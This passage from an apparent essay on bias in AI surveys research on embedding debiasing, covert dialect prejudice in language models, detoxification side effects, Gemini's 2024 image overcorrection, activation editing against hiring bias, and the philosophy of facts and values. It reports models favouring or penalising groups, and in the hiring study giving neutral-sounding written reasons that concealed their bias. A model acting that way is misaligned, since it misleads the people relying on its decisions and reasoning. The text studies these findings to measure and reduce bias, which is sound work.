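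Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined how the supposedly neutral words related to one another. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original embedding and had a program sort all 1,000 into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the words' original gender lean with 99.9% accuracy before debiasing and 92.5% after. Accuracy after debiasing was 85.6% for another method, designed to confine gender to a single removable number while the embedding is learned. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the words Bolukbasi and colleagues had debiased, and it correctly predicted the original lean of 89% of 4,000 others.

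Removing the gender direction left the other 299 dimensions largely unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screened job applications could therefore still learn to prefer men without using any openly gendered word.

The 92.5% doesn't measure how much unfairness remained, because some of the words would be close in any good embedding. "Nurse" and "caregiver", for example, are related because nurses care for people. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already pointed out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for better reasons than gender. Still, anyone could recover the words' gender associations, which justifies Gonen and Goldberg's conclusion that the methods mostly hid the bias.

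Large language models can also retain biases that a test does not examine. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 models short texts in African American English and asked about the writers. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the researchers also gave the models a version of it in standard American English. No prompt in this part of the study mentioned race.

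The models associated the African American English texts with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid", and matched their writers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when it was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In imaginary murder cases, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with added errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain these results.

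They compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with it, to see what the feedback had changed. The table shows how favourable the models' adjectives were, from −2 to +2.

| What the model saw | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A direct reference to African Americans | +0.22 | +1.05 |
| A text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant. The two products may differ in more than human feedback, so the comparison can't show exactly how much of the improvement came from that feedback. But whatever made GPT-3.5 more positive about African Americans when a prompt named them had no clear effect on its response to their dialect.

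Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Common preference datasets lack examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally, and RLHF tends to preserve whatever the raters weren't asked about. The prejudice against the dialect was already there and didn't grow significantly when the open stereotypes improved, so the result doesn't fit Resnik's image of a balloon, in which a bias squeezed in one place bulges out in another. A developer who tested only for open stereotypes would have missed this prejudice.

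How much bias a test finds depends partly on the task. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning but were in different dialects. The models rated the African American English versions worse even when shown one tweet at a time. The disparity generally grew when they were shown both together, as they might be when ranking job candidates. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger.

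Ratings that favour opposite dialects cancel out in an average, as left-wing and right-wing answers do on a political questionnaire. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also averaged the size of the differences, ignoring their direction. This measure generally rose in side-by-side comparisons too.

Telling the three models which dialect each tweet was in made the side-by-side disparities larger for two of them. Kondapally and colleagues conclude that developers haven't solved open bias either. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, but they asked about African Americans directly, while Kondapally and colleagues named only the dialect. A model could therefore have learned to speak well of African Americans and still rate their English lower.

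### Corrections that brought in another bias

Efforts to make models less offensive have sometimes harmed the people they were meant to protect. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied four techniques to GPT-2. One trained it further on harmless comments, and the others used a classifier or a second model to steer it away from toxic words or discard toxic answers. All four made the output less toxic.

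But the models also became worse at predicting harmless text, some kinds more than others. With one steering technique, perplexity (the model's uncertainty about the next token) rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. As the researchers strengthened another technique, that ratio climbed to nearly 400. People who compared the models' continuations also found that the detoxified models were more likely to go off topic when the prompt was in African American English.

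Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the comments that all four techniques had learned from. People had labelled these comments as toxic or harmless, and raters who don't know African American English often mistake ordinary phrases for abuse. Abusive comments also often target minorities, so words for those minorities are common in toxic text. The techniques learned to avoid the dialect and the words for minorities along with the abuse, much as filtering the C4 corpus with a word list had removed harmless pages about gay people.

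This is a clear example of replacement, and it fits Resnik's balloon well. But it was caused by faulty labels, so it doesn't show that every correction must have this effect. Xu and colleagues suggest better labelling, which would cost more, and training methods that are less affected by biased labels. A developer who used them might reduce abusive output with much less damage to the model's handling of the dialect.

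Kondapally and colleagues tried to train dialect bias out of a small Llama model, with mixed results. They trained it to give each African American English tweet the score it had previously given the standard English version. They chose those scores because they were less negative, and say they didn't mean to make standard English the norm. When the model rated tweets separately, the training reduced the disparity for about half the traits but increased it for others. The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved, so the mixed overall result is more reliable than the result for any one trait. The gains didn't carry over consistently to side-by-side comparisons. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better than the training, but its effects varied more with the wording and between runs.

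The best-known case of overcorrection came in February 2024, when people who asked Google's Gemini to draw German soldiers from 1943 received images that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google paused Gemini's drawing of people and explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

Google's original aim was reasonable for requests such as "a chief executive", where showing more women can make the pictures more accurate as well as more equal. But a user who asked for German soldiers in 1943 had named a particular group and time, so the historical record was the obvious reference. Google applied the same correction to both requests, which made the pictures of soldiers less accurate.

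*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) treats the Gemini pictures as a symptom of a wider problem, arguing that developers often regard any difference in how a model treats groups as unfair, even where the groups actually differ. Its other examples include Claude stating that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women, and Gemini suggesting the English actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China.

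They trace part of the problem to the tests. Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models, they classify 32 as assuming that a fair model treats groups identically. A model that ignored all group differences could do very well on such tests. They therefore wrote eight new sets of questions, each with 1,000 questions where the groups differ in a relevant way and 1,000 where they should be treated alike. On the first thousand, their measure is

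DiffAware = correct answers / all answers

Each question has three options, one for each group and one for "no difference". A model that always chooses "no difference" scores 0, and one that guesses scores about one third. A second measure penalises the opposite mistake of finding differences where the groups should be treated alike. A model that always favours one group can't do well on both measures.

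After testing ten models, Wang and colleagues warn that existing debiasing methods can backfire. In one of their examples, asking a model to reconsider its answer to avoid bias can lead it to abandon a correct answer about a difference between groups and say that the groups don't differ.

Half of Wang and colleagues' question sets are about facts. People who disagree about compulsory military service for women can still agree that the American draft applies only to men, so a model that answers otherwise is wrong. The other half depend on values, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit more members of some group. A person who opposes affirmative action might reject the answer key, and a low score would then show only that the model's answers differed from the views of the people who wrote it. Wang and colleagues recognise this and want anyone who writes such questions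 to state the values behind them. They also generally advise against averaging the eight scores.

### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

Hiring is the clearest example here of a bias that was reduced with little side effect, but only after a simpler correction had failed. Earlier researchers gave models pairs of job applications that differed only in details such as the applicant's name, and found that telling the models not to discriminate largely removed differences by race and gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

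The bias came back, even though every prompt still contained one of four instructions against it. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, and every significant bias favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. This happened with both open and commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias, because it gave neutral-sounding reasons for their decisions.

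Post-training may have overcorrected an older bias, but tests of finished models can't establish that. The direction of the bias is still surprising, because models judged writers of African American English more harshly in tests of dialect. The studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a single score for "racial bias" could be badly misleading, since a model might favour an applicant with a typically Black name and mark down the same person's writing.

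Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal representations instead of their instructions. In each layer, they averaged the lists of numbers representing texts about Black people and those representing texts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, associated with race. They did the same for gender. For each direction, they calculated the midpoint between the two groups:

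b = ½ (r₁ · u + r₂ · u)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two averages. While the model is running, the edit moves the list for every application, v, to that midpoint:

v_new = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose the groups average 3 and 1 along the race direction, so the midpoint is 2. An application at 2.8 moves down to 2, and one at 1.1 moves up to 2. The model can no longer use this direction to tell them apart, but the components at right angles to it stay the same. The researchers first tried setting the value to zero, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with neutral words, but this damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. Zero may be far from the values that normally occur in a model, whereas the midpoint lies between two ordinary values.

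After the edit, differences in interview rates were typically under 1% and always under 2.5%. Most of the models otherwise changed little. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B, but by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. In the simple tests where the models had shown little bias before the edit, the average acceptance rate changed by no more than 1.8%.

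The edit also worked on clues that the researchers had not used to build it. They had found the directions from short, artificial texts, but the edit reduced bias in decisions about real résumés. It also reduced bias when the résumés were anonymous but mentioned an alumni network, a clue that deleting names would not remove. Some listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others listed Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that these colleges differ in more than race, but if the bias had come mainly from prestige or location, an edit aimed only at race would probably not have reduced it so much.

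Like the method that Gonen and Goldberg criticised, this one removes a direction from a list of numbers. The evidence for it is better because Karvonen and Marks measured decisions about applicants, not just whether the direction had gone. Information about race may well remain elsewhere in the model, as information about gender did in the embeddings, but it no longer had much effect on who got an interview, which is what matters to the applicants. The result is also a counterexample to the idea that a bias always reappears elsewhere at full size, at least among the effects they measured.

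The edit still depends on the value judgment that two otherwise identical applicants should have the same chance of an interview whatever their race or gender. Many people with opposed politics share that judgment, and discrimination laws often require employers to follow it. The edit also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer who rents a closed model can't make it without the developer's help.

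Leaving the edit on for every task would also be a mistake. A model that can't represent gender properly might be better at screening engineers but worse at explaining who is subject to the American draft. Because the edit works while the model is running and doesn't change its weights, a developer could switch it on for hiring and off for legal questions.

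## Whether facts can be kept apart from values, and whether some values are better founded

Karvonen and Marks's edit to hiring models combined a measurement of interview rates with the value judgment that race and gender shouldn't matter. If facts and values were always this easy to separate, a company could build a model that stated only facts and left the values to its users.

If facts cannot be kept apart from values, it becomes more plausible that removing bias from AI only replaces one set of values with another. But that would be a serious criticism of removing bias only if no set of values is better founded than any other.

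### From "is" to "ought"

The 18th-century philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morality often move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. Purely factual premises never logically imply a conclusion about what anyone should do. Suppose a chatbot has accurate figures showing that a city's rents rose by 8% last year and that a cap would have saved the average tenant $600. These figures alone don't imply that the city should cap rents. That conclusion also requires a value judgment about how much tenants' savings matter compared with landlords' income.

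To a developer, this looks like a way to make a model neutral. The model gives the figures and leaves the user to supply the missing premise, as in Venugopal's conditional answer about the two scholarship students.

Hume's gap doesn't show that values are arbitrary. In *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (2004), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson points out that evidence doesn't logically imply scientific theories either. A thousand white swans are evidence that all swans are white but don't prove it, and one black swan refutes it. Facts might likewise count for or against a value without proving it.

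The recipe also requires words that describe without judging. In 2002 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that many words both describe and judge. Philosophers call the ideas behind such words thick concepts, and "cruel" is a standard example. A parent who calls a teacher cruel tells other parents something about how the teacher treats children and also condemns it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the example of a "dangerous technology", which combines a claim about what the technology might do with a judgment about the risk.

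A chatbot could try to avoid such words. If a user asked whether a certain king was cruel, it might reply that he had prisoners executed in front of their families. This is informative, but it doesn't answer the question, and choosing that act from a forty-year reign suggests a judgment. Describing a massacre in a flat, statistical tone could suggest one too, since readers might conclude that there is doubt about whether it was wrong.

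The philosopher John Dupré argues that science can't do without thick words, because people care about results that affect human interests. One can often translate a thick description into neutral language, but something gets lost. He says physicists can describe an electron's charge neutrally only because nothing in our lives depends on whether it is positive or negative.

Even so, thick words have factual content. Someone who calls a dentist cruel for drilling a tooth under anaesthetic has misunderstood either what the dentist is doing or what "cruel" means. People who disagree about most of politics still agree about many cases of cruelty, and a model can be right or wrong about those cases. Putnam's argument is therefore a good objection to trying to remove every value from a model's descriptions, but it doesn't imply that all descriptions are equally good.

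### Accepting a claim or reporting its probability

A chatbot that avoided thick words would still have to decide when the evidence was good enough to state something without qualification. Johnson argues that this decision depends on the consequences of a mistake. That argument has a long history in the philosophy of science, and its best-known statement is Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953).

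Rudner thought that the usual arguments for values in science were weak. Opponents could admit that scientists have prejudices, and that they choose which problems to study, and still reply that neither is part of the scientific method. He therefore looked for a value judgment inside the method itself:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
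3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

People demand much better evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statisticians make a similar choice when they set a significance level, and nothing in the data determines which level to use. If there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level will still give a false positive about one time in twenty, and a test at the 1% level about one time in a hundred.

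Three years later, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey responded in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. He argued that they should report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. To use invented percentages, suppose tests on a sample make it 99.5% probable that the batch is safe. The doctor needs 99.99%, but the vet needs only 99%. If a scientist accepts that the batch is safe, the doctor will take too great a risk. If the scientist rejects it, the vet will throw away a usable vaccine. If the scientist just reports the 99.5%, both can make the right decision. Always applying the strictest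 standard wouldn't help, because it would be wrong for everyone with less at stake.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to determine that a probability is 99.5% is to accept the hypothesis that it is 99.5%, which requires the same kind of value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and conceded that these might be fatal. He also admitted that scientists do not work the way he described, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

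Jeffrey seems right that being confident of something differs from accepting a claim about one's confidence. A person can be fairly sure that it will rain without having any belief about how sure they are. But someone has to decide how much checking a chatbot should do before it reports a figure. A ten-second search might be enough for a question about belt buckles but not for one about a vaccine.

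The philosopher Heather Douglas gives a stronger answer to Jeffrey by arguing that values affect the evidence before anyone calculates a probability. She examined experiments that tested whether dioxin, a toxic chemical, causes cancer in rats. Experts disagreed about whether some tissue samples were cancerous. Suppose that 10 of 50 rats clearly have cancer and another six are borderline. The cancer rate is 20% if the researchers count the borderline cases as benign and 32% if they count them as cancerous. Someone who worries most about missing a danger to the public has a reason to prefer the second figure, and any probability based on the cancer rate depends on that choice. The researchers could report both rates, but they make many such choices in a single study and can't report every combination.

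Isaac Levi defended the value-free ideal by arguing that people who become scientists commit themselves to their profession's standards of inference, such as the 5% significance level, so they needn't weigh the consequences of error each time. A developer's written policy on when a model may state things without qualification would work in much the same way. The model could apply the policy without a new value judgment in every conversation, though whoever wrote the policy would have made one.

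Jeffrey's proposal can therefore reduce the influence of values on a model's answers without eliminating it. "About 99.5%, judging from a sample" is more useful to the doctor and the vet than "safe", because people who weigh the risks differently can both use it without relying on somebody else's opinion of how bad a mistake would be. Values can still affect the answer through how the researchers classified their samples.

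### Training for truth and getting a political slant

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a reward model only to prefer true statements affects its political leaning. Ordinary preference data combines truthfulness with helpfulness and harmlessness, so a slant in an ordinary reward model could come from any of the three. To isolate truthfulness, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to prefer the true answer in pairs of true and false answers.

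They took the pairs from four sources: TruthfulQA; FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia; SciQ, a set of science questions; and 4,000 simple statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini. They trained three open base models from the Pythia family, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on each source separately, and ran each of the 12 combinations five times. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

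In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average, and the gap was usually larger in bigger models. These models are small and old by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of how far today's chatbots lean. It is still an important warning for developers who assume that training a model for truth can't affect its politics.

Fulay and colleagues considered two explanations. The truthfulness data might have contained political material, but they found it in only about 2% of TruthfulQA and under 1% of the other sources, and they removed it before training. The wording might also have skewed the models' results. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both happened to use "not" more often, a model could have learned to penalise the word. To test this, they trained a much simpler program that uses only runs of up to three words.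 It leaned the same way as the reward models on the machine-written statements, so wording may explain that part of the result, but its lean had no clear relationship to theirs on the other three sources.

Another possibility is that the left is right more often. This is plausible for climate change, where left-leaning statements may rest more often on well-established science, but it doesn't fit the results for other topics. When the study's overall and topic-specific estimates are added together, the models trained only on truthfulness data scored left-leaning statements on labour unions about 0.23 points higher than right-leaning ones, but scored right-leaning statements on the death penalty about 0.15 points higher. The science questions and Wikipedia facts in that data don't settle whether a state should execute murderers. Many of the test statements express values, such as the claim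 that parents should be free to choose their children's early education, so it isn't clear what a high truth score would mean for them.

The models may instead have learned during pretraining that certain political views tend to appear in the same kinds of text as reliable facts. If so, rewarding truth would also reward the politics of people who write accurately about other subjects. The test might also be uneven. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and when Fulay and colleagues had another model, Gemma, classify them, it gave the left-leaning statements an average 81% probability of being liberal but the right-leaning ones only an average 65% probability of being conservative. Fulay and colleagues leave open what causes the slant and whether training for truth produces more of it than training for other goals.

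Even if the cause were known, people would disagree about whether the slant was a fault. Anderson distinguishes impartiality from neutrality, two ideals that people often confuse. Scientists are impartial when they accept a theory only for its evidence and for merits such as consistency and scope. A theory is neutral when it neither presupposes nor supports any moral or political value. Impartial judgment doesn't guarantee a neutral result, because the evidence may favour one side. A model could therefore weigh every claim fairly and still agree with one party more often than the other.

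### Measuring preference and rigour separately

An executive order that President Trump issued in July 2025 requires AI systems that the US government uses to be both ideologically neutral and truth-seeking. David Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, best known for his research on forecasting, object that it doesn't explain how to measure either goal or what to do when they conflict. In *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, they suggest giving every model two scores:

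- Viewpoint preference (VP) measures how far a model favours some views, people or institutions over others, whether or not the facts justify it.
- Epistemic integrity (EI) measures how well it tests hypotheses, weighs evidence, represents other people's perspectives, recalls facts and makes forecasts.

They then define ideological bias as

IB = VP × (1 − EI)

If a model's reasoning is perfect, EI is 1 and its ideological bias is zero, however strongly it favours one side. If it ignores the truth completely, EI is 0 and all of its preference counts as bias. Here are four invented models:

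| Model | VP | EI | IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preferences, careful reasoning | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Strong preferences, careless reasoning | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Weak preferences, careless reasoning | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| No preferences, no regard for evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first and third models have the same ideological bias, but most people would much rather consult the first. The fourth has no ideological bias, but it would treat the claims that the earth is flat and that it is round as equally credible. These cases are a good reason to report both scores, as Rozado and Tetlock intend, rather than only their product.

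An overall EI score could also hide poor reasoning on one topic. A model that reasoned well about everything except immigration might have an EI of 0.95, and the formula would then discount its slant on immigration by 95%. The formula is even harder to apply to disputes that evidence can't settle, such as abortion. Two models could reason perfectly and still take opposite sides because they weighed the same considerations differently. The formula would give both an ideological bias of zero, but many users would find that score hard to accept for a model that kept arguing for one side.

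The most useful part of the framework is what Rozado and Tetlock call a turnabout test, in which a model judges two versions of the same case that differ only in a political cue. For example, it might grade the design of a study that finds a gun law reduced murders, then grade an identical design with the opposite finding. If it praises the first and criticises the second, it has applied a double standard, and we can tell this without knowing whether the law reduced murders.

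It is sometimes reasonable to treat the two studies differently. If fifty earlier studies had found that the law reduced murders, a careful reader would be quicker to believe another study that agreed with them. But the earlier findings wouldn't make the same design any worse in a study that disagreed, so the test question should be about the quality of the method, not whether the conclusion is true.

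A 2026 update on Manifund reports two groups of experiments on thirty models. In one group, the models judged largely nonpolitical material such as mathematical proofs, computer code and CVs, and the researchers varied the politics of the person associated with it. The models slightly favoured people on the left, and more capable models did so less. In the other group, the evidence itself had a political setting, such as a news article or data on whether a policy had worked. The lean to the left was larger in these experiments, and more capable models were no better. Telling the models to be rigorous, to reason for longer or to ignore irrelevant political cues reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

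These results partly answer the question about fault that Fulay and colleagues' study raises. When a model judges matched evidence differently because of its politics, it isn't responding impartially to the quality of that evidence. But the two projects used different models and tasks, so the new results don't explain the old ones. The researchers also plan to give some of the tasks to people, which would show whether human readers are more consistent.

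Cues other than political ones can also affect a model's judgment. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, describes a study of five chat systems whose assessments of an argument changed with its stated source. The effect depended on what the argument said, so a fixed preference for some sources can't explain it. An earlier, exploratory test suggested that the systems were influenced by the views they associated with a source. Loi wants developers to write explicit rules for how their systems form and express beliefs, so that other people can challenge those rules.

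### Antony's bias paradox

People can use a turnabout test even if their politics differ, but some corrections also depend on a contested value. If everyone has biases, including the person making the correction, it isn't obvious what could make one bias worse than another.

Feminist philosophers have faced this problem since the 1980s. Many of them argued that the ideal of perfect impartiality was an illusion, because all knowledge depends on the knower's circumstances. They also argued that male bias had distorted history, biology and philosophy. Louise Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, calls the conflict between these two criticisms the bias paradox. She explains that if nobody can be impartial, and impartiality isn't even a good ideal, it is hard to say what was wrong with the men's partiality.

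As Deborah Heikes argues in *The bias paradox* (2004), the paradox affects not only feminism but any view that gives up absolute objectivity and still holds that some perspectives are better than others. A critic who says every AI model is biased, then complains about the bias of one company's model, has the same problem.

Antony answers that bias isn't bad in itself. She uses the word for any tendency or inclination, whereas Kelly reserves it for departures from a norm. A magician can use a biased coin to entertain an audience, but using it to win bets from people who think it is fair would be cheating. People, like machines, also need inductive biases to learn anything. Young children master a language from a limited sample of speech, which Noam Chomsky says is possible only because they are born with strong assumptions about what a grammar can be like.

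Antony holds that whether a bias is harmful depends on the environment in which it operates. People readily agree that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only a tiny fraction of ticks do. This habit of generalising from a rare but dangerous property helps people avoid ticks, but it can also produce a false and damaging belief about a whole religion after a few of its members commit a terrible crime.

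An unjust environment can even make a harmful generalisation true. Antony thinks it is probably true that most women value family over career. But if someone uses this to explain why elite universities employ so few women scientists, listeners are likely to infer that women's natures are the cause. They may overlook the working conditions that force women, but not men, to choose between family and career. A chatbot that gave this explanation could mislead the user about causes even if it repeated an accurate survey result. Adding the missing causes would reflect a concern with injustice and also make the answer more accurate.

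Her answer is helpful for language models because it draws attention to the corpus and the task as well as the learning method. Whether an association is harmful depends partly on the society that produced the text and on what people use the model for. A model that links women with nursing might help a historian study old newspapers but harm a woman applying to be a surgeon.

But this only partly resolves the paradox, because someone still has to judge which environments are unjust. *Philosophy of Science Analytic Feminist Approaches* describes a test that depends less on that judgment: whether a bias helps or hinders the goals of science, such as finding significant truths. A critic of the women scientists example could apply this test without first agreeing about feminism, since an explanation that leaves out major causes is poor.

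Antony also retains a notion of objectivity, which she defines by what inquirers want rather than what they assume. An inquiry is more objective the less the inquirers' desires favour a particular result. Tobacco companies, for instance, shouldn't finance research on the health effects of smoking. An instruction that made Grok ignore sources accusing Musk of spreading misinformation would fail this standard if its purpose was to protect the head of the company, whether or not the accusations were true.

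People with no stake in a question can still be ignorant about it, and people with a large stake sometimes notice what others miss. Women, for example, had an obvious interest in exposing male bias. Antony therefore wants inquiry to include people with different interests, rather than individuals with none, so that no group with a common interest controls it. This improves the chance of finding a mistake, though people in a varied group can still all make the same mistake.

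### Values that fix the conclusion in advance

Anderson proposes a more specific test, which is whether an inquiry can still reach an unwelcome answer. Values can legitimately influence which questions people ask and which evidence they look for, but they mustn't drive the inquiry to a predetermined conclusion.

Her case study is feminist research on divorce. To see how the test might apply, suppose researchers who regard divorce as a tragedy ask people only what they lost by it. However many people they interview, they can't discover that anyone benefited. Researchers who think divorce can free women from bad marriages might also ask what people gained. Their values prompted the questions, but the answers could still show that most women were worse off. Only the second study passes the test, even though values influenced both.

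Critics of feminist science object that researchers with political commitments will ignore inconvenient facts. Anderson notices that this objection assumes facts can count for or against values, which the critics often deny. If facts couldn't, none could be inconvenient for a political cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* points out that, in that case, people who wanted to keep women out of mathematics wouldn't have bothered to argue that women couldn't do it, and feminists wouldn't have bothered to reply.

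Anderson thinks the critics should fear dogmatism, the disposition to believe something regardless of the evidence. People do revise their deepest values. For example, millions of committed Communists in Eastern Europe lost their faith after living under Communism. Sharyn Clough, in *Getting to the Point*, explains that Anderson treats such emotional experiences, as well as scientific findings, as evidence about values.

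Emotions are risky evidence, since somebody who grew up in a racist society may feel disgust at a mixed marriage. Anderson's comparison with science is useful because observations can mislead too, and people check them against other observations. That disgust might fade once the person got to know the couple, but if it didn't, people would need some other reason to reject it.

The test separates some of the AI corrections that the replacement view treats alike. DeepSeek's R1 gave its statement about Taiwan even when the user asked about a share price, so nothing in the question could have changed the result. Gemini added racial diversity to pictures of German soldiers in 1943 despite historical evidence against it. Karvonen and Marks also started from a value, but their tests could have shown that their edit failed, and the first version of the edit did fail on some models.

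The test itself relies on a value, openness to evidence. But anyone who argues that a correction made a model worse is already offering reasons and expecting others to respond to them, so they can't easily dismiss openness to reasons as just another preference.

A more serious limitation is that incompatible values can both pass. One developer might want pictures of chief executives to match the workforce, and another might want equal representation of women and men because they expect it to encourage girls. Both could be willing to change their minds. Evidence that the pictures had no effect on girls would weaken the second developer's case, but if the pictures had a small effect, the two might still disagree about whether it justified making them less accurate.

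### Realists, relativists and constructivists

Whether one of these developers could have better values, not just different ones, is a question for metaethics, the part of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what could make them true.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, slavery was wrong in the 1850s even where most voters approved of it, so a model that condemned it would have had better values than one that reflected those voters' opinions. Some realists think that people learn moral facts much as they learn scientific ones, by testing their beliefs against experience. For example, one group of feminist philosophers argues that its own values are true and that the evidence supports them.

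On this view, the "only" in the replacement view is wrong whenever a correction replaces a mistaken value with a true one. But it is hard to know when that has happened. People have disagreed about many moral questions for centuries, and a company that trained its model on what it sincerely believed to be the moral truth could be wrong. Realists can reply that scientists disagree too, and that many moral disputes persist because people have interests at stake or wrong beliefs about the facts. They may be right, but developers would still have no list of correct answers, which is a reason to be cautious about contested questions.

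Moral relativists hold that a claim such as "discrimination is wrong" is true or false only relative to some standard, such as a society's moral code. A relativist can say that the edited hiring model is better by the standards of a society that values equal opportunity, but would deny that it is better by a standard that binds everyone, including people who reject equal opportunity.

Relativism gives the strong form of the replacement view less support than it may seem to. If every moral ranking depends on a standard, so does the claim that all sets of values are equally good, and a consistent relativist can't make that claim independently of any standard. Relativists can also criticise a company by its own standard. If the company says it values equal treatment but its model rejects people because of their dialect, correcting the model improves it by that standard.

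Constructivists look for a middle position, holding that moral principles are valid because they would result from a suitable procedure, not because they describe independent facts. John Rawls, for example, asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. For a hiring model, the question becomes what rule people would want it to follow if they didn't know their own race or gender. Most would probably reject a rule that marked applicants down for either, because it might count against them.

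Like Rawls's approach, Stray's maximum equal approval depends on what different people could accept. But Stray counts the approval people actually give, while Rawls asks what they would choose under fair conditions. Rawls's method therefore avoids the problem that slavery poses for a survey of voters, because people who might turn out to be enslaved would have a strong reason to reject slavery.

Critics of constructivism reply that somebody has to design the procedure. Hiding people's race from them but not their religion would be a moral choice, and a different procedure might justify different principles. Constructivists can defend their design by showing that it fits judgments people hold firmly after reflection, but then the principles depend partly on those judgments and not only on the procedure.

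A sceptic could reject all three positions and deny that any values are better founded than others, even relative to a standard. That would support the strong replacement view about values. But a true statement would still be better than a false one, so the sceptic would have no reason to deny that correcting the date of a law improves a model.

Developers therefore don't have to settle the metaethical dispute before correcting most of the faults described here. A realist, a relativist and a constructivist could all agree that a model shouldn't invent historical facts, grade the same study by two standards or break the rules its own developer has announced. They would find it much harder to agree on what to tell a company whose users sincerely wanted a model that treated women as inferior. The realist could call the users' values mistaken, and the constructivist could say that women would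 never have agreed to them under fair conditions. The relativist could condemn them by the standards of a society that values equality, but would have to admit that the users might have a different standard.

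## Who decides what counts as a true fact for a model

People who agree that a model shouldn't invent facts can still disagree about which claims are facts, so somebody has to decide what the model will say. Governments, professional fact-checkers, groups of ordinary people and the companies that build models already make some of these decisions. They use different methods and make different mistakes, some of which are much easier to correct than others.

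### The US government as a customer

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids a model to manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

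The order's examples mix two kinds of fault. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in its pictures, which is a factual error. Another model's answer was that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, which is a moral judgment, though one very few people would share.

The order also counts critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as part of DEI. This is in tension with the truth-seeking principle because some of these ideas involve empirical claims. Psychologists who study unconscious bias, for example, run experiments to find out whether people who sincerely reject prejudice still treat groups differently, and they disagree about how well the standard tests predict behaviour. A truthful model would describe that disagreement. But the order is against the "incorporation"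 of the concept, so a cautious company might train its model to avoid the subject.

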